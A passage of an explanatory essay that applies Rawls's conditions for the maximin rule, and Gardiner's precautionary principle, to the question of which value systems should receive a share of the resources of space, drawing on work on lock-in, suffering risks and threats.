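# Rawls's conditions for maximin and the choice of which value systems share the cosmic future

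## The decision and the rule

Maximin is a rule for making decisions when the chooser does not know how things will turn out. Under this rule, the chooser takes the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls used maximin to support his principles for a just society. He thought it a poor rule for most purposes, but he named three conditions that make it reasonable.

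Rawls was writing about constitutions and economic institutions. Some philosophers and AI researchers have recently taken up the much larger choice of who should get to use the matter, energy and time that a civilisation spreading through space could reach. Some candidates for a share hold values that others find pointless or repellent, and nobody can be certain who is right. Playing safe is appealing here, so it matters whether Rawls's conditions for maximin hold. No one seems to have published an answer to that question, but the premises for one are scattered through work on justice, precaution and the long-term future.

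### Sharing out the cosmic future

The cosmic future is everything that could be done with those resources. Nearly all of it lies outside the solar system, so *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research group Forethought, treats decisions about who owns deep space as decisions about almost everything that will ever happen. Allocating the cosmic future means deciding who may use which resources, and under what rules.

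The recipients are value systems. A value system here is a set of views about what is good, together with the people or other agents who would use resources to promote it. Both parts matter because nothing gets built without agents, and what they build could differ greatly depending on their views. A church, a school of utilitarians, or a population of AI systems with goals of their own could each be a value system.

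A value system is included if it gets some resources or some say over the cosmic future, and excluded if it gets neither. Most ways of sharing out space would exclude somebody as a side effect. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a few of them. Under "finders keepers", the groups that are powerful when the first ships leave take everything. An auction favours whoever is richest when it is held. A principled procedure avoids both problems, but the principle might be a bad one. Voting can also exclude people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that a majority could ban activities that a minority values highly, even if the majority is merely indifferent to them.

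People are already arguing about particular cases. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the arrival of superintelligent AI should go. Its epilogue gives people across the world tradeable claims on space. In the online discussion, one commenter objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. A defender replied that the scenario bans slavery and torture, and that living and letting live has worked better than most other deals between rival faiths. The commenter did not think this was enough, because even without slavery and torture, a galaxy controlled by people with the wrong values might hold only a small part of the good it could have held.

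The defender's reply amounts to limited inclusion, in which a value system receives a share on enforced conditions, such as a ban on creating suffering. Enforcing such conditions across millions of light-years would be hard. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent AI with the power to stop its colony from breaking a short universal code. This is meant to address the risk that a single rogue star system could create suffering on an astronomical scale while its neighbours were unable to intervene.

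So the chooser can err by denying a share to a value system that deserved one (wrongful exclusion) or by granting a share to one that did not (wrongful inclusion).

### Why there may be only one chance

People eventually correct most political mistakes, even if it takes generations, but several writers doubt that this will hold for space. Forethought rests the case mainly on defence dominance, a situation in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If star systems are strongly defence-dominant, the first owners can keep them for as long as they like. They might sell some or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. The first settlement could also be quick. The same essay estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the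 Milky Way and to the reachable galaxies beyond.

Institutions could become as durable as territory. A dominant power might train an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. Past rulers died and their heirs wanted other things, but a constitution enforced this way would not depend on a ruler's survival or an heir's aims.

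Researchers call this kind of event lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman count a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run state was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. Forethought adopts their definition. A feature can be locked in even if change remains possible, as long as the people with power are very unlikely to make the change.

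None of this is certain, and some of it depends on what people decide. Forethought recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. The satellite organisation Intelsat is a precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay from July 2026, objects to handing out permanent titles at the moment AI takes off. It proposes allocating the first thousand light-years now and leaving each further shell to a later civic process. *AI 2040* raises a similar possibility, with a tenth of the resources going out now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* raises a more basic doubt. It considers it a failure of imagination to think that today's property rights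 will survive superintelligence and extend to galaxies.

Allocating the galaxies in stages helps, though perhaps less than it seems to. Each share is still permanent once someone has settled and fortified it, and whoever does well in the first round will have more influence over the second. Staging also does more to correct wrongful exclusion than wrongful inclusion, because unallocated galaxies can still go to a value system that was wrongly left out, while those already given to one that was wrongly let in may be impossible to recover. Once all the resources have been allocated, both mistakes are equally hard to undo, and that is when the choice of decision rule matters most.

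### The rule, and Rawls's table

Rawls explains maximin with a small table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars. The chooser has three decisions available, d1 to d3. One of three circumstances, c1 to c3, will obtain, and the chooser cannot affect which. The last column, which Rawls leaves to the reader, gives the lowest number in each row.

| Decision | c1 | c2 | c3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
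| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Under maximin, only the last column matters. A gain of 500 dollars is better than a loss of 700 or 800, so the rule selects d3. If g(i, j) is the gain from decision i in circumstance j, the rule selects the i for which the minimum of g(i, j) over all j is greatest. The worst outcome of the chosen option is the guaranteed minimum, because the chooser is sure to get at least that much.

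The revised edition of 1999 misprints the result of d3 under c1 as −5. The first edition has 5, which matches Rawls's commentary that the worst that can happen under d3 is that one "gains five hundred dollars", whereas either of the other decisions may bring a loss. Maximin would pick d3 even with the misprint, since losing 500 dollars is better than losing 700 or 800. A guaranteed minimum can therefore be a bad result, as long as every other option could turn out worse.

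The usual alternative is to maximise expected value. The chooser multiplies each gain by the probability of its circumstance, adds the products in each row, and takes the row with the highest total. If the three circumstances are equally likely, both rules recommend d3, which has an expected value of about 633 dollars, compared with about 433 each for d1 and d2. But if c1 has only one chance in ten, and c2 and c3 are equally likely, d2 has an expected value of 865 dollars, d1 830 and d3 680. Maximin still recommends d3, and would do so even if c1 had one chance in a million, so someone who follows it acts roughly as if the bad circumstance were the one to plan for, however unlikely the evidence shows it to be.

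Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, accordingly describes the rule as an extremely pessimistic standard. Rawls himself wrote that it is clearly "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", and he gave a case where it can go badly wrong. One option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always picks the second, since 1/n is more than 0. This is sensible at n = 2, but at n = 1,000,000 the chooser gives up a chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls answered that such cases do not come up in designing a society, because the way economies and institutions work rules them out. That answer depends on facts about societies, and nobody has shown that similar facts hold for galaxies.

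### What the chooser does not know

Whether this kind of pessimism is foolish depends a good deal on what the chooser knows about the probabilities. Decision theorists speak of risk when the chooser knows them, as with dice or a well-studied disease. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the chooser can list the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. The encyclopedia entry *Maximin Principle* distinguishes both from games, in which the result depends on what other players choose. Rawls's table is not a game, because no opponent decides whether c1 comes about.

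Maximin ignores probabilities, so using it under risk discards information. Less is lost under Knightian uncertainty, where maximin becomes a serious candidate, though only one of many. Hubin, in *Minimizing Maximin*, called decision under ignorance perhaps the most controversial area of decision theory.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between factual uncertainty, which is about what the world is like or what an action will cause, and moral uncertainty, which is about which moral view is right. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Better evidence could settle their disagreement, but not one between someone who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well and someone who thinks that getting what one wants does. Today those two can agree on a great deal, since good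 health, for example, serves both aims. With the resources of a galaxy and the technology to reshape minds, they would build very different worlds. Most of the uncertainty about which value systems deserve a share is moral, and it is an open question whether probabilities make sense for moral uncertainty.

### Worst case and worst-off

Maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty, is easy to confuse with Rawls's difference principle, which is a principle of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the difference principle requires economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible. Economists sometimes call it "the maximin criterion", but Rawls asked readers not to because the two are distinct.

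Under maximin, the table's columns are states of the world, only one of which will turn out to be real, so the choice is about prudence. If the columns were three people instead, all three results would be real at once, and the choice would be about fairness, because choosing d3 would protect the poorest person but leave the other two somewhat worse off.

Rawls's thought experiment, the original position, connects the two ideas. People choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it. Each position in the society is therefore a possible outcome for the person choosing, so being cautious about outcomes means being concerned for whoever ends up worst off.

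The distinction has practical consequences for how space is divided. Someone might want every value system to have a decent share because leaving any of them with nothing would be unfair. This view resembles the difference principle, applied to value systems instead of people. Maximin, applied to the value of the future as a whole, includes no such fairness requirement, so it would leave out a group entirely if doing so gave the best worst case.

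### The example of V

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose one group, the holders, controls the whole cosmic future. They must make a single yes-or-no decision about whether to let a value system, V, use distant galaxies. They hardly want these galaxies themselves, because they can do nearly everything they care about close to home. (The example adapts a division between the Milky Way and everything beyond it from Forethought's discussion of moral trade.) The holders do not know whether V is right about what is good, mistaken but harmless, or abhorrent. An empty future has a value of 0, the best attainable future has a value of 100, and any future worse than an empty one has a negative value.

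| | V is right | V is mistaken but harmless | V is abhorrent | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude V | 1 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Include V | 95 | 88 | −200 | −200 |

If V is right and the holders shut it out, the future scores only 1, because almost everything worth doing goes undone and what the holders build near home adds next to nothing. Letting V in would have raised the score to 95. If V is mistaken but harmless, its followers fill the distant galaxies with things of no value, which lowers the score by two points, since the holders had little use for the space. If V is abhorrent, its followers might fill those galaxies with suffering, a harm twice as large as the greatest attainable good. On some moral views bads weigh more than goods, and Forethought notes that some bads may also take far fewer resources to produce.

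The three columns mainly represent moral possibilities, but they also depend on facts, such as whether V's followers would carry out the plan they announce. Readers who doubt that there are moral truths can take "right" to mean something weaker, such as what the holders would endorse after long, careful reflection.

Maximin recommends exclusion because the worst case is 1 under exclusion and −200 under inclusion. Exclusion guarantees the holders a minimum of 1, which is barely better than a future in which nothing ever happens.

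Whether expected value favours including or excluding V depends on the probabilities. If V has a 30 per cent chance of being right and a 5 per cent chance of being abhorrent, inclusion has the higher expected value, at about 76 to 63. If the chance that V is right drops to 10 per cent and the difference is added to the chance that it is harmless, exclusion has the higher expected value, at about 81 to 74. The holders would therefore have to know, or at least be willing to guess, how likely a moral view is to be true.

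Maximin doesn't require them to make that guess, but it also ignores the sizes of the numbers. Suppose that V at its worst would leave the distant galaxies and everything else empty, so that the −200 became 0. Under maximin, the holders would still choose exclusion, giving up a possible 95 to secure a minimum of 1 instead of 0. Whether they could defend that choice depends on Rawls's three conditions.

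## Rawls's three conditions and Gardiner's precautionary principle

Rawls's three conditions describe when a sensible person could accept a rule that ignores both the probabilities and the sizes of the gains and losses.

Rawls took the conditions from the economist William Fellner, who set them out in *Probability and Profit* (1965). In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks Rawls adapted them significantly.

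The first condition is that the chooser has "some reason for sharply discounting estimates" of how likely each outcome is. The reason might be that nobody can know the likelihoods, or that what people do know about them is extremely insecure. Rawls thought it especially reasonable to distrust the estimates when the decision is a fundamental one that the chooser has to justify to others.

The second condition is that the chooser "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain" above the guaranteed minimum, so it is not worth taking a chance to get more. The third is that the options maximin rejects "have outcomes that one can hardly accept".

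Whether the conditions on gains and losses hold depends on what the chooser cares about as well as on the figures in the table. In Rawls's table, maximin selects d3, which guarantees a gain of 500 dollars. Suppose the chooser needs 500 dollars for an operation and would lose her home if she lost 700. The extra 900 dollars that d2 might bring would matter little to her, so both conditions hold. Neither would hold for a rich gambler facing the same table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. To check the conditions, a chooser also has to know how much the differences between outcomes matter to her.

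### Why the conditions hold in the original position

Rawls used the conditions to argue for two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, and the second combines fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle. Their main rival is the principle of average utility, under which a society arranges its institutions to make average well-being as high as possible. The parties in the original position have to choose between the two principles and average utility, and Rawls argued that their situation meets all three conditions to a very high degree.

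Rawls designed the veil of ignorance so that the condition on probabilities holds. The parties have no basis for estimating what their society is like or where they will stand in it, and they must choose principles that will seem reasonable to their descendants. They know even less than a chooser under Knightian uncertainty, because they cannot list all the possible circumstances. For this reason Rawls claimed only that his principles are related to maximin, and he warned that tables of numbers make the parties look better informed than they are.

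Rawls spends much of his book arguing that the condition on gains is met. If a society governed by the two principles would be workable and reasonably efficient, even its least advantaged members would have a satisfactory minimum, and the parties might see little reason to try for more. Rawls thought the argument practically decisive if basic liberties take priority over wealth, because people who accept that priority do not want to gain wealth by giving up their liberties.

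The minimum therefore has to be good. In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, Rawls (2001) admitted that the original book had never expressly said so. Some readers had misread the minimum as a natural level below which a person's well-being falls towards minus infinity, but Rawls meant the life of the least advantaged people in a just society, which he considered highly satisfactory.

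The principle of average utility might permit losses as severe as slavery or serfdom if the benefits to others were large enough. In the restatement, Rawls preferred a less extreme example, in which a sizable majority gains by limiting the political and religious freedoms of a small, weak minority. He thought the parties would have to regard that outcome as intolerable.

Rawls also argued from the nature of agreements. Someone making an individual choice can gamble, and if she loses she can try to repair the damage. But the parties are making a permanently binding agreement, and nobody can agree in good faith to terms that she could not keep if things went badly for her. Rawls called the burden of keeping such terms the strains of commitment.

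Rawls's discussion of religion is the part of his argument closest to the choice between value systems. The parties do not know whether the people they represent belong to a majority or a minority faith. They could give minorities less freedom of conscience and hope that those they represent are in the majority. Rawls argued that anyone who gambled this way would not understand what religious conviction is, because believers do not regard their convictions as negotiable.

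The holders in the example of V are in a quite different position from these parties. They know who they are and what they value. If they wrongly exclude V, most of the harm is to V's followers and to whatever good those followers would have done. The holders are also deciding about V without its agreement, so they can learn little from the strains of commitment unless they first imagine themselves in the position of V's followers. But like the parties' decision, theirs may be irreversible, and they would certainly have to justify it to others.

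### How far each condition has to hold

*A Theory of Justice* leaves it unclear whether maximin needs all three conditions. Rawls wrote that the rule holds "only in situations marked by certain special features", which makes the features sound necessary. But he also wrote that they work best in combination, and that in the ideal case for maximin all three hold to the highest degree. This suggests that maximin might still apply when the conditions are less fully met.

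The restatement is clearer. Rawls there treats each condition as a matter of degree and explains what it takes for each to hold fully.

| Condition | Holds when | Holds fully when |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The chooser has no reliable basis for estimating them | The concept of probability does not even apply |
| Gains | The guaranteed minimum is quite satisfactory | The guaranteed minimum is completely satisfactory |
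| Losses | The worst outcomes of all the other options are significantly below the guaranteed minimum | Those outcomes are far below it and altogether intolerable |

No condition has to hold fully. Rawls described one sufficient combination, in which the condition on losses holds fully, the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory, and the condition on probabilities holds at least partly. He did not say that maximin is still reasonable when one of the conditions fails entirely. Even when all three hold, he claimed only that the rule is a useful way for the parties to organise their thinking. When the economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin as a general rule of rational choice, Rawls answered that he had never proposed it as one.

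The condition on gains changed a little between the two books, from how much the chooser cares for more than the minimum to how good the minimum is. A chooser with a good minimum usually cares less about getting more, but not always. A researcher with a secure and pleasant job has a satisfactory minimum, but she might still care enormously about the chance a riskier job would give her to cure a disease. The same could be true of a civilisation that is comfortable on a few planets and could fill galaxies.

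Rawls also changed how he ranked the conditions. He wrote in the restatement that the one on probabilities has "a relatively minor role" and that the other two are crucial. He was discussing only the comparison between his two principles and average utility, in which he believed that the conditions on gains and losses hold to a high degree. In the book's second comparison, the rival keeps the basic liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility above a guaranteed minimum. There he relied mainly on other ideas, such as reciprocity between citizens.

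Rawls also kept the condition on probabilities in the first comparison. He played it down partly to avoid hard problems in the theory of probability, but he still assumed that it holds to a significant degree. To secure this, he stipulated that a probability is well founded only if it rests on established facts or well-supported beliefs about the world. He acknowledged that this fits every interpretation of probability except a general subjectivist or Bayesian one, on which probabilities are degrees of belief. Even a long historical record may not meet this standard. There have been more aristocracies, theocracies and dictatorships than democracies, but Rawls thought it idle to infer from this which kind of society the parties should expect.

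When Rawls's other two conditions hold strongly, they can make up for weakness in the one on probabilities. Suppose a cautious option yields m whatever happens, while a risky option yields m + s if things go well and m − L if they go badly. If p is the chance that they go badly, the cautious option has the higher expected value when p is greater than s/(s + L). If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, caution is better whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. The chooser does not need to know p, only that it is above that threshold. If there is nothing to gain, s is 0 and any chance of disaster makes caution better. Sunstein compares Rawls's cases to a "negative freeroll", a bet in which one can lose but cannot really win.

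The example of V is very different. Suppose for simplicity that V is either right or abhorrent. On the invented numbers, including V is better than excluding it by 94 points if V is right, and worse by 290 points if V is abhorrent. Exclusion then has the higher expected value only if the chance that V is abhorrent is above 94/384, or about 24 per cent. If the holders have no idea whether the chance is above or below that figure, maximin and expected value could easily lead to opposite choices. The condition on probabilities therefore has a major role in this choice, regardless of what Rawls said about its role in his own.

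A utilitarian might object that Rawls has simply given his parties an unusual utility curve, one that rises steeply up to the guaranteed minimum and is nearly flat beyond it. Rawls was willing to accept the curve as a summary, but he insisted that its shape comes from a moral ideal of citizens as free and equal, not from people's actual preferences. Anyone who applies his conditions to space also needs a basis for the curve's shape, and value systems differ on where the curve flattens, or whether it does.

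### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Rawls applied the conditions to an imaginary choice, but the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, applied them to real ones to defend the idea of a precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Precautionary principles tell governments to guard against serious harm even before scientists are certain that an activity will cause it. Critics object that the strong versions forbid everything. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, repeats an example in which a government considers deep cuts in carbon emissions. Under a strong principle, it must make the cuts because climate change could be a disaster, and it must not make them because they could cause a depression, then chaos, then dictatorship. Clarke accepts that maximin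 avoids this contradiction, because it is a rule for comparing the options and choosing one.

Gardiner illustrated maximin with a choice between two offers, which Sunstein quotes. With the first, you either receive 100 dollars or are shot; with the second, you either receive 50 dollars or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein points out that the first might still be better if it were almost certain to pay out and the second almost certain to bring the slap, so the example has to stipulate that nobody can assign probabilities.

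The guaranteed minimum under the second offer is the slap, since the 50 dollars may never come. The offer is attractive because a slap is easy to put up with and 100 dollars is not much to miss. If the prize for risking the bullet were a cure for the chooser's dying child, the bullet would be just as bad and the probabilities just as obscure, but a parent might reasonably take the risk. The condition on gains would then fail, and maximin would no longer seem obviously right.

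Under Gardiner's principle, decision-makers should take precautions when Rawls's three conditions hold. As Clarke states them, the conditions are that decision-makers lack reliable information about probabilities or have reason to discount it sharply, that they "care relatively little" for gains above the minimum, and that the alternatives are unacceptable. Gardiner's wording of the second condition is somewhat weaker than Rawls's "very little, if anything". Gardiner argued that running the risk might well seem foolhardy when the conditions hold.

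Gardiner added a fourth condition, the realism requirement, which counts only credible threats as worst cases. Without it, anyone could block any action by imagining a terrible enough result. The philosopher Hopster observes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on this point, though they dispute most others. They have had less success explaining what makes a threat credible, and according to Clarke, Gardiner admitted that he had no principled test.

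The requirement can determine what maximin recommends. If the holders concluded that the abhorrent version of V was unrealistic and deleted that column from the table, the worst outcome of including V would rise from −200 to 88. The worst outcome of excluding V would still be 1, so maximin would recommend including it.

Gardiner claimed that his principle fits our intuitions about some core cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of these is buying insurance, where the buyer pays a modest premium to avoid ruin. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the claim and argues that a handful of different navigation practices together fit those intuitions better. If this is right, it counts against the principle as a complete account of precaution, but the principle could still be good advice when all its conditions hold.

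### What climate policy gives up

Gardiner applied the principle mainly to climate change. In a later survey, *Ethics and climate change* (2010), he went through the conditions one by one. Some of the projected effects are severe or catastrophic, and presumably unacceptable. The probabilities are open to doubt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches probabilities to many of its projections, but most of these probabilities rest on expert judgement and not directly on known causal mechanisms. Someone who distrusts such judgements can treat the problem as one of Knightian uncertainty.

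Gardiner recognised that the condition on gains was more contentious. Sunstein had objected that it threatens to limit the principle to trivial cases, and that it does not hold for global warming because reducing emissions costs so much. Gardiner answered that the monetary cost is not what matters. Suppose the world could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent quality of life by delaying the accumulation of pure luxuries for two years. The luxuries might be worth a vast amount of money, but going without them would be relatively unimportant compared with averting a catastrophe. He concluded that the real dispute is over how to interpret the condition, and that settling it would take substantial work in ethics.

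This is a good answer for the case he describes, where the minimum is decent and the luxuries are only delayed. But a value system could lose its share of the galaxies permanently, and that share may be the main thing its adherents care about.

The answer is also ambiguous. If caring little for a gain means caring little compared with the catastrophe, then any gain will seem small once the catastrophe is bad enough, and the condition on gains would add almost nothing to the condition on losses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition on gains in much this way, as the claim that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain could outweigh them. Rawls's wording suggests the separate question of how much the gain is worth to someone who already has the guaranteed minimum. The surgical patient would not much mind missing another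 900 dollars even if d2 carried no risk of losing her home. Separating the two questions makes the conditions harder to satisfy, but it also makes each one worth checking.

Climate policy shows another difficulty in applying Rawls's thought experiment to a real decision. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue that Rawls could make maximin rational because he was free to define the situation. He gave the parties clear options and made them all face the same choice. Climate policy, by contrast, has no single decision-maker, and nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like. The precautions may also carry grave risks of their own. Steigleder et al. therefore deny that the choice is between a possible catastrophe and a modest cost.

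Their point applies to space as well. The example of V has one group of holders and two options, but an actual decision would involve many groups and many options, including several forms of limited inclusion. Maximin can be applied to a long list of options, but only if the chooser knows the worst outcome of each. Steigleder and colleagues have good reason to suspect that people underestimate how bad the worst outcome could be for whichever option they consider safe.

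### Clarke's objection

Clarke thinks that Gardiner avoids the contradiction in strong precautionary principles, but that his conditions, especially the one on gains, leave too few cases for his principle to cover. People often appeal to precaution when the potential gains matter a great deal to them.

His example is genetically modified crops. Supporters say the crops could give humanity a secure food supply, and that this outweighs the risks. Opponents reply that the crops are unlikely to provide it and that the risks are greater than supporters admit, but they don't deny that a secure food supply is important. The condition on gains therefore appears to fail, even though people often invoke precaution in this case.

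Gardiner had anticipated the example. Opponents argue that the crops probably won't bring food security and that the world could achieve it without them. Gardiner suggested that both arguments are really about whether the condition on gains holds. Clarke finds this highly implausible. He says the effort opponents put into addressing food security shows that they care about it very much.

Clarke is right about what the opponents care about, but the condition concerns only what the crops would add to the guaranteed minimum. If the world can secure its food supply without the crops, the guaranteed minimum under a ban already includes a secure food supply. An opponent can then care enormously about food security and still care very little about what the crops would add, so Gardiner's answer works to that extent.

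It does not work for the other argument. The claim that the crops are unlikely to bring food security is about probability, and it does not change how valuable the gain would be. Anyone who relies on this claim is trusting a probability estimate, so they can hardly defend maximin on the ground that such estimates deserve little trust.

People who want to exclude V could argue that the holders can produce by other means whatever good V would have produced, which is a claim about gains above the minimum. They could also argue that V is probably wrong, but in that case they should be prepared to give a rough probability and compare expected values.

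Taken as a complaint about scope, Clarke's objection is a problem for those who want one principle for regulating every new technology, but not for Rawls, who expected maximin to apply only in unusual circumstances. It leaves open whether dividing up the cosmic future is one of those circumstances. In a footnote, Clarke raises another problem that may be more serious for space than for farming. People may be unable to agree whether extreme global warming is worse than extreme famine, and there may be no rational way to decide, yet maximin can't be applied without an answer. Followers of different value systems would often rank the worst futures differently, so maximin would give them different advice even if they agreed on all the facts.

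### Three tests

Before checking the three conditions, the chooser has to list the credible outcomes of each option and find which option maximin selects. The chooser needs this to identify the guaranteed minimum and the options the rule rejects.

1. Probabilities: can the chooser defend any estimate that would settle the choice, by pointing to established facts or well-supported beliefs? If so, the condition fails. The estimate need not be exact. Sunstein speaks of bounded uncertainty when people know only that a probability lies within some range, and a range can be enough. If V is either right or abhorrent, and the holders have good evidence that the chance of its being abhorrent is between 1 and 10 per cent, the whole range is below the 24 per cent at which exclusion becomes the better bet.

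2. Gains: is the guaranteed minimum satisfactory, and would the best that the rejected options could bring add little to it? Both answers have to be yes, and the chooser should measure the gain from the guaranteed minimum and leave the feared catastrophe out of the comparison. On the invented numbers the holders fail both parts. Excluding V guarantees them a future worth 1, and including it could bring one worth 95.

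3. Losses: does every rejected option have a credible outcome that is intolerable and far below the guaranteed minimum? The holders pass if V might really produce a future worth −200. They fail if the worst V could do is leave the universe empty. An empty future may well be intolerable, but a future worth 1 is almost as bad, so choosing the guaranteed minimum would have protected them from very little.

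## The view that the conditions hold and doubtful value systems should be excluded

Rawls's argument would justify excluding V only if the holders met all three conditions, and with the invented numbers they did not meet the one on gains. People who would still exclude V can answer that those numbers undervalue a modest future and understate how bad a terrible one would be. Their premises come mostly from writers who worry about suffering in the far future, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

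### Guessing what V would do

The condition on probabilities is the easiest to defend. No value system has controlled a galaxy, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probabilities. V's followers have a record on Earth, but they built it while living among people who could punish them. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The example suggests that outside pressure can change what people sincerely believe, which is mildly reassuring. But a group with a galaxy to itself would face no outside pressure, so its good behaviour today may not last.

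V's values could also drift. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Nobody has yet gone very far in moral reflection. With superintelligent advisers and the ability to redesign their own minds, V's followers could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years and arrive at values that they would not recognise today. Holders who carefully studied V's doctrines would therefore learn only where its values start.

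The case for exclusion need not depend entirely on the probabilities being unknown. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of acting on unknown odds, from risk-avoidance, paying more attention to worse outcomes even when the odds are known. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precautionary principles. Risk-avoidant holders could therefore exclude V even if they had reliable odds. But they would not have to consider only the worst case, and if they gave the other outcomes any weight, a small enough chance of disaster might not be decisive.

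### How inclusion could end in suffering

To pass the test on losses, holders of this view need to show that inclusion could credibly lead to an outcome far worse than an empty universe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, describes several such outcomes. It defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. An event that created 10^25 unhappy beings would qualify even in a future with 10^35 happy ones, or ten billion for each unhappy one. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) distinguishes these risks from existential risk, which people often understand mainly as the risk of human extinction.

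DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, separates intentional harm from suffering that is an unintended consequence of pursuing another large goal. Punishment is the most obvious motive for intentional harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. The same respondents also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and most of these people might not build a hell if they could. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss deliberate suffering as a purely hypothetical concern.

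Unintended suffering requires no malice. Althaus and Gloor imagine a powerful AI system, or an economy that no longer serves human interests, filling space with worker robots, factories and supercomputers that simulate ancestral Earths for scientific purposes. Some of this machinery might contain minds that suffer. A system with no concern for suffering would create such minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. Factory farming is a partial precedent. It did not exist in 1900, and it developed because people wanted cheap meat, without any need for malice toward animals.

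Althaus and Gloor concede that each scenario is speculative, but only one has to come true. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent. This is a fair point about credible routes, though adding fanciful ones would achieve little. They also admit that machinery built for other purposes might contain happy minds. They answer that people's ideas of what is valuable are complex and fragile, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as very good than as very bad, and an indifferent builder would be more likely to produce the bad ones.

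### Threats

The holders of a value system might also create suffering to get something from others. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or he refuses and she carries out the threat, he will probably think the world worse than it would have been without her.

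Alice gains nothing by carrying out the threat once Bob has refused, so he may doubt that she would, and a threat works only if the victim believes it. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help strangers trade with each other. Alice could presumably use the same technology to bind herself in advance to carrying out a cruel threat. If Bob had bound himself just as firmly never to give in, she would carry out the threat even though neither of them wanted that.

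Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a small share of resources spent on executed threats could cancel most of the future's value. Suppose that a fraction f of all resources goes on executed threats and the rest on good things. If a unit of resources does k times as much harm when spent on threats as it does good when spent well, the total value is

(1 − f) − kf.

With k = 1, threats would have to consume half of everything to cancel the good, while with k = 99, 1 per cent would be enough.

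They give three reasons why k might be large. Suffering might matter more morally than happiness, or it might take fewer resources to produce. Goods and bads might also add up separately, with a limit on how much the goods can add but no limit on how much the bads can subtract. Once a civilisation has reached that limit, another flourishing galaxy adds nothing, but each additional act of cruelty still makes things worse. No single value of k describes this case, because the balance worsens as the future gets larger.

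This argument shows how bad executed threats could be, but not how common they would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into the subject deeply. Public writing on it is scarce, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even at some sacrifice, but do not recommend excluding value systems that might make them.

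Supporters of exclusion would say it is the surest way to prevent threats, because a group without galaxies has less to threaten with. The case for exclusion is strongest when a group cannot bargain. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics' sacred values often rule out compromise, and that fanatics may even welcome conflict. But exclusion gives a group a grievance, and unless the holders also disarm it at home, they may provoke the threat they were trying to avoid.

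### Why more happiness might not be worth the risk

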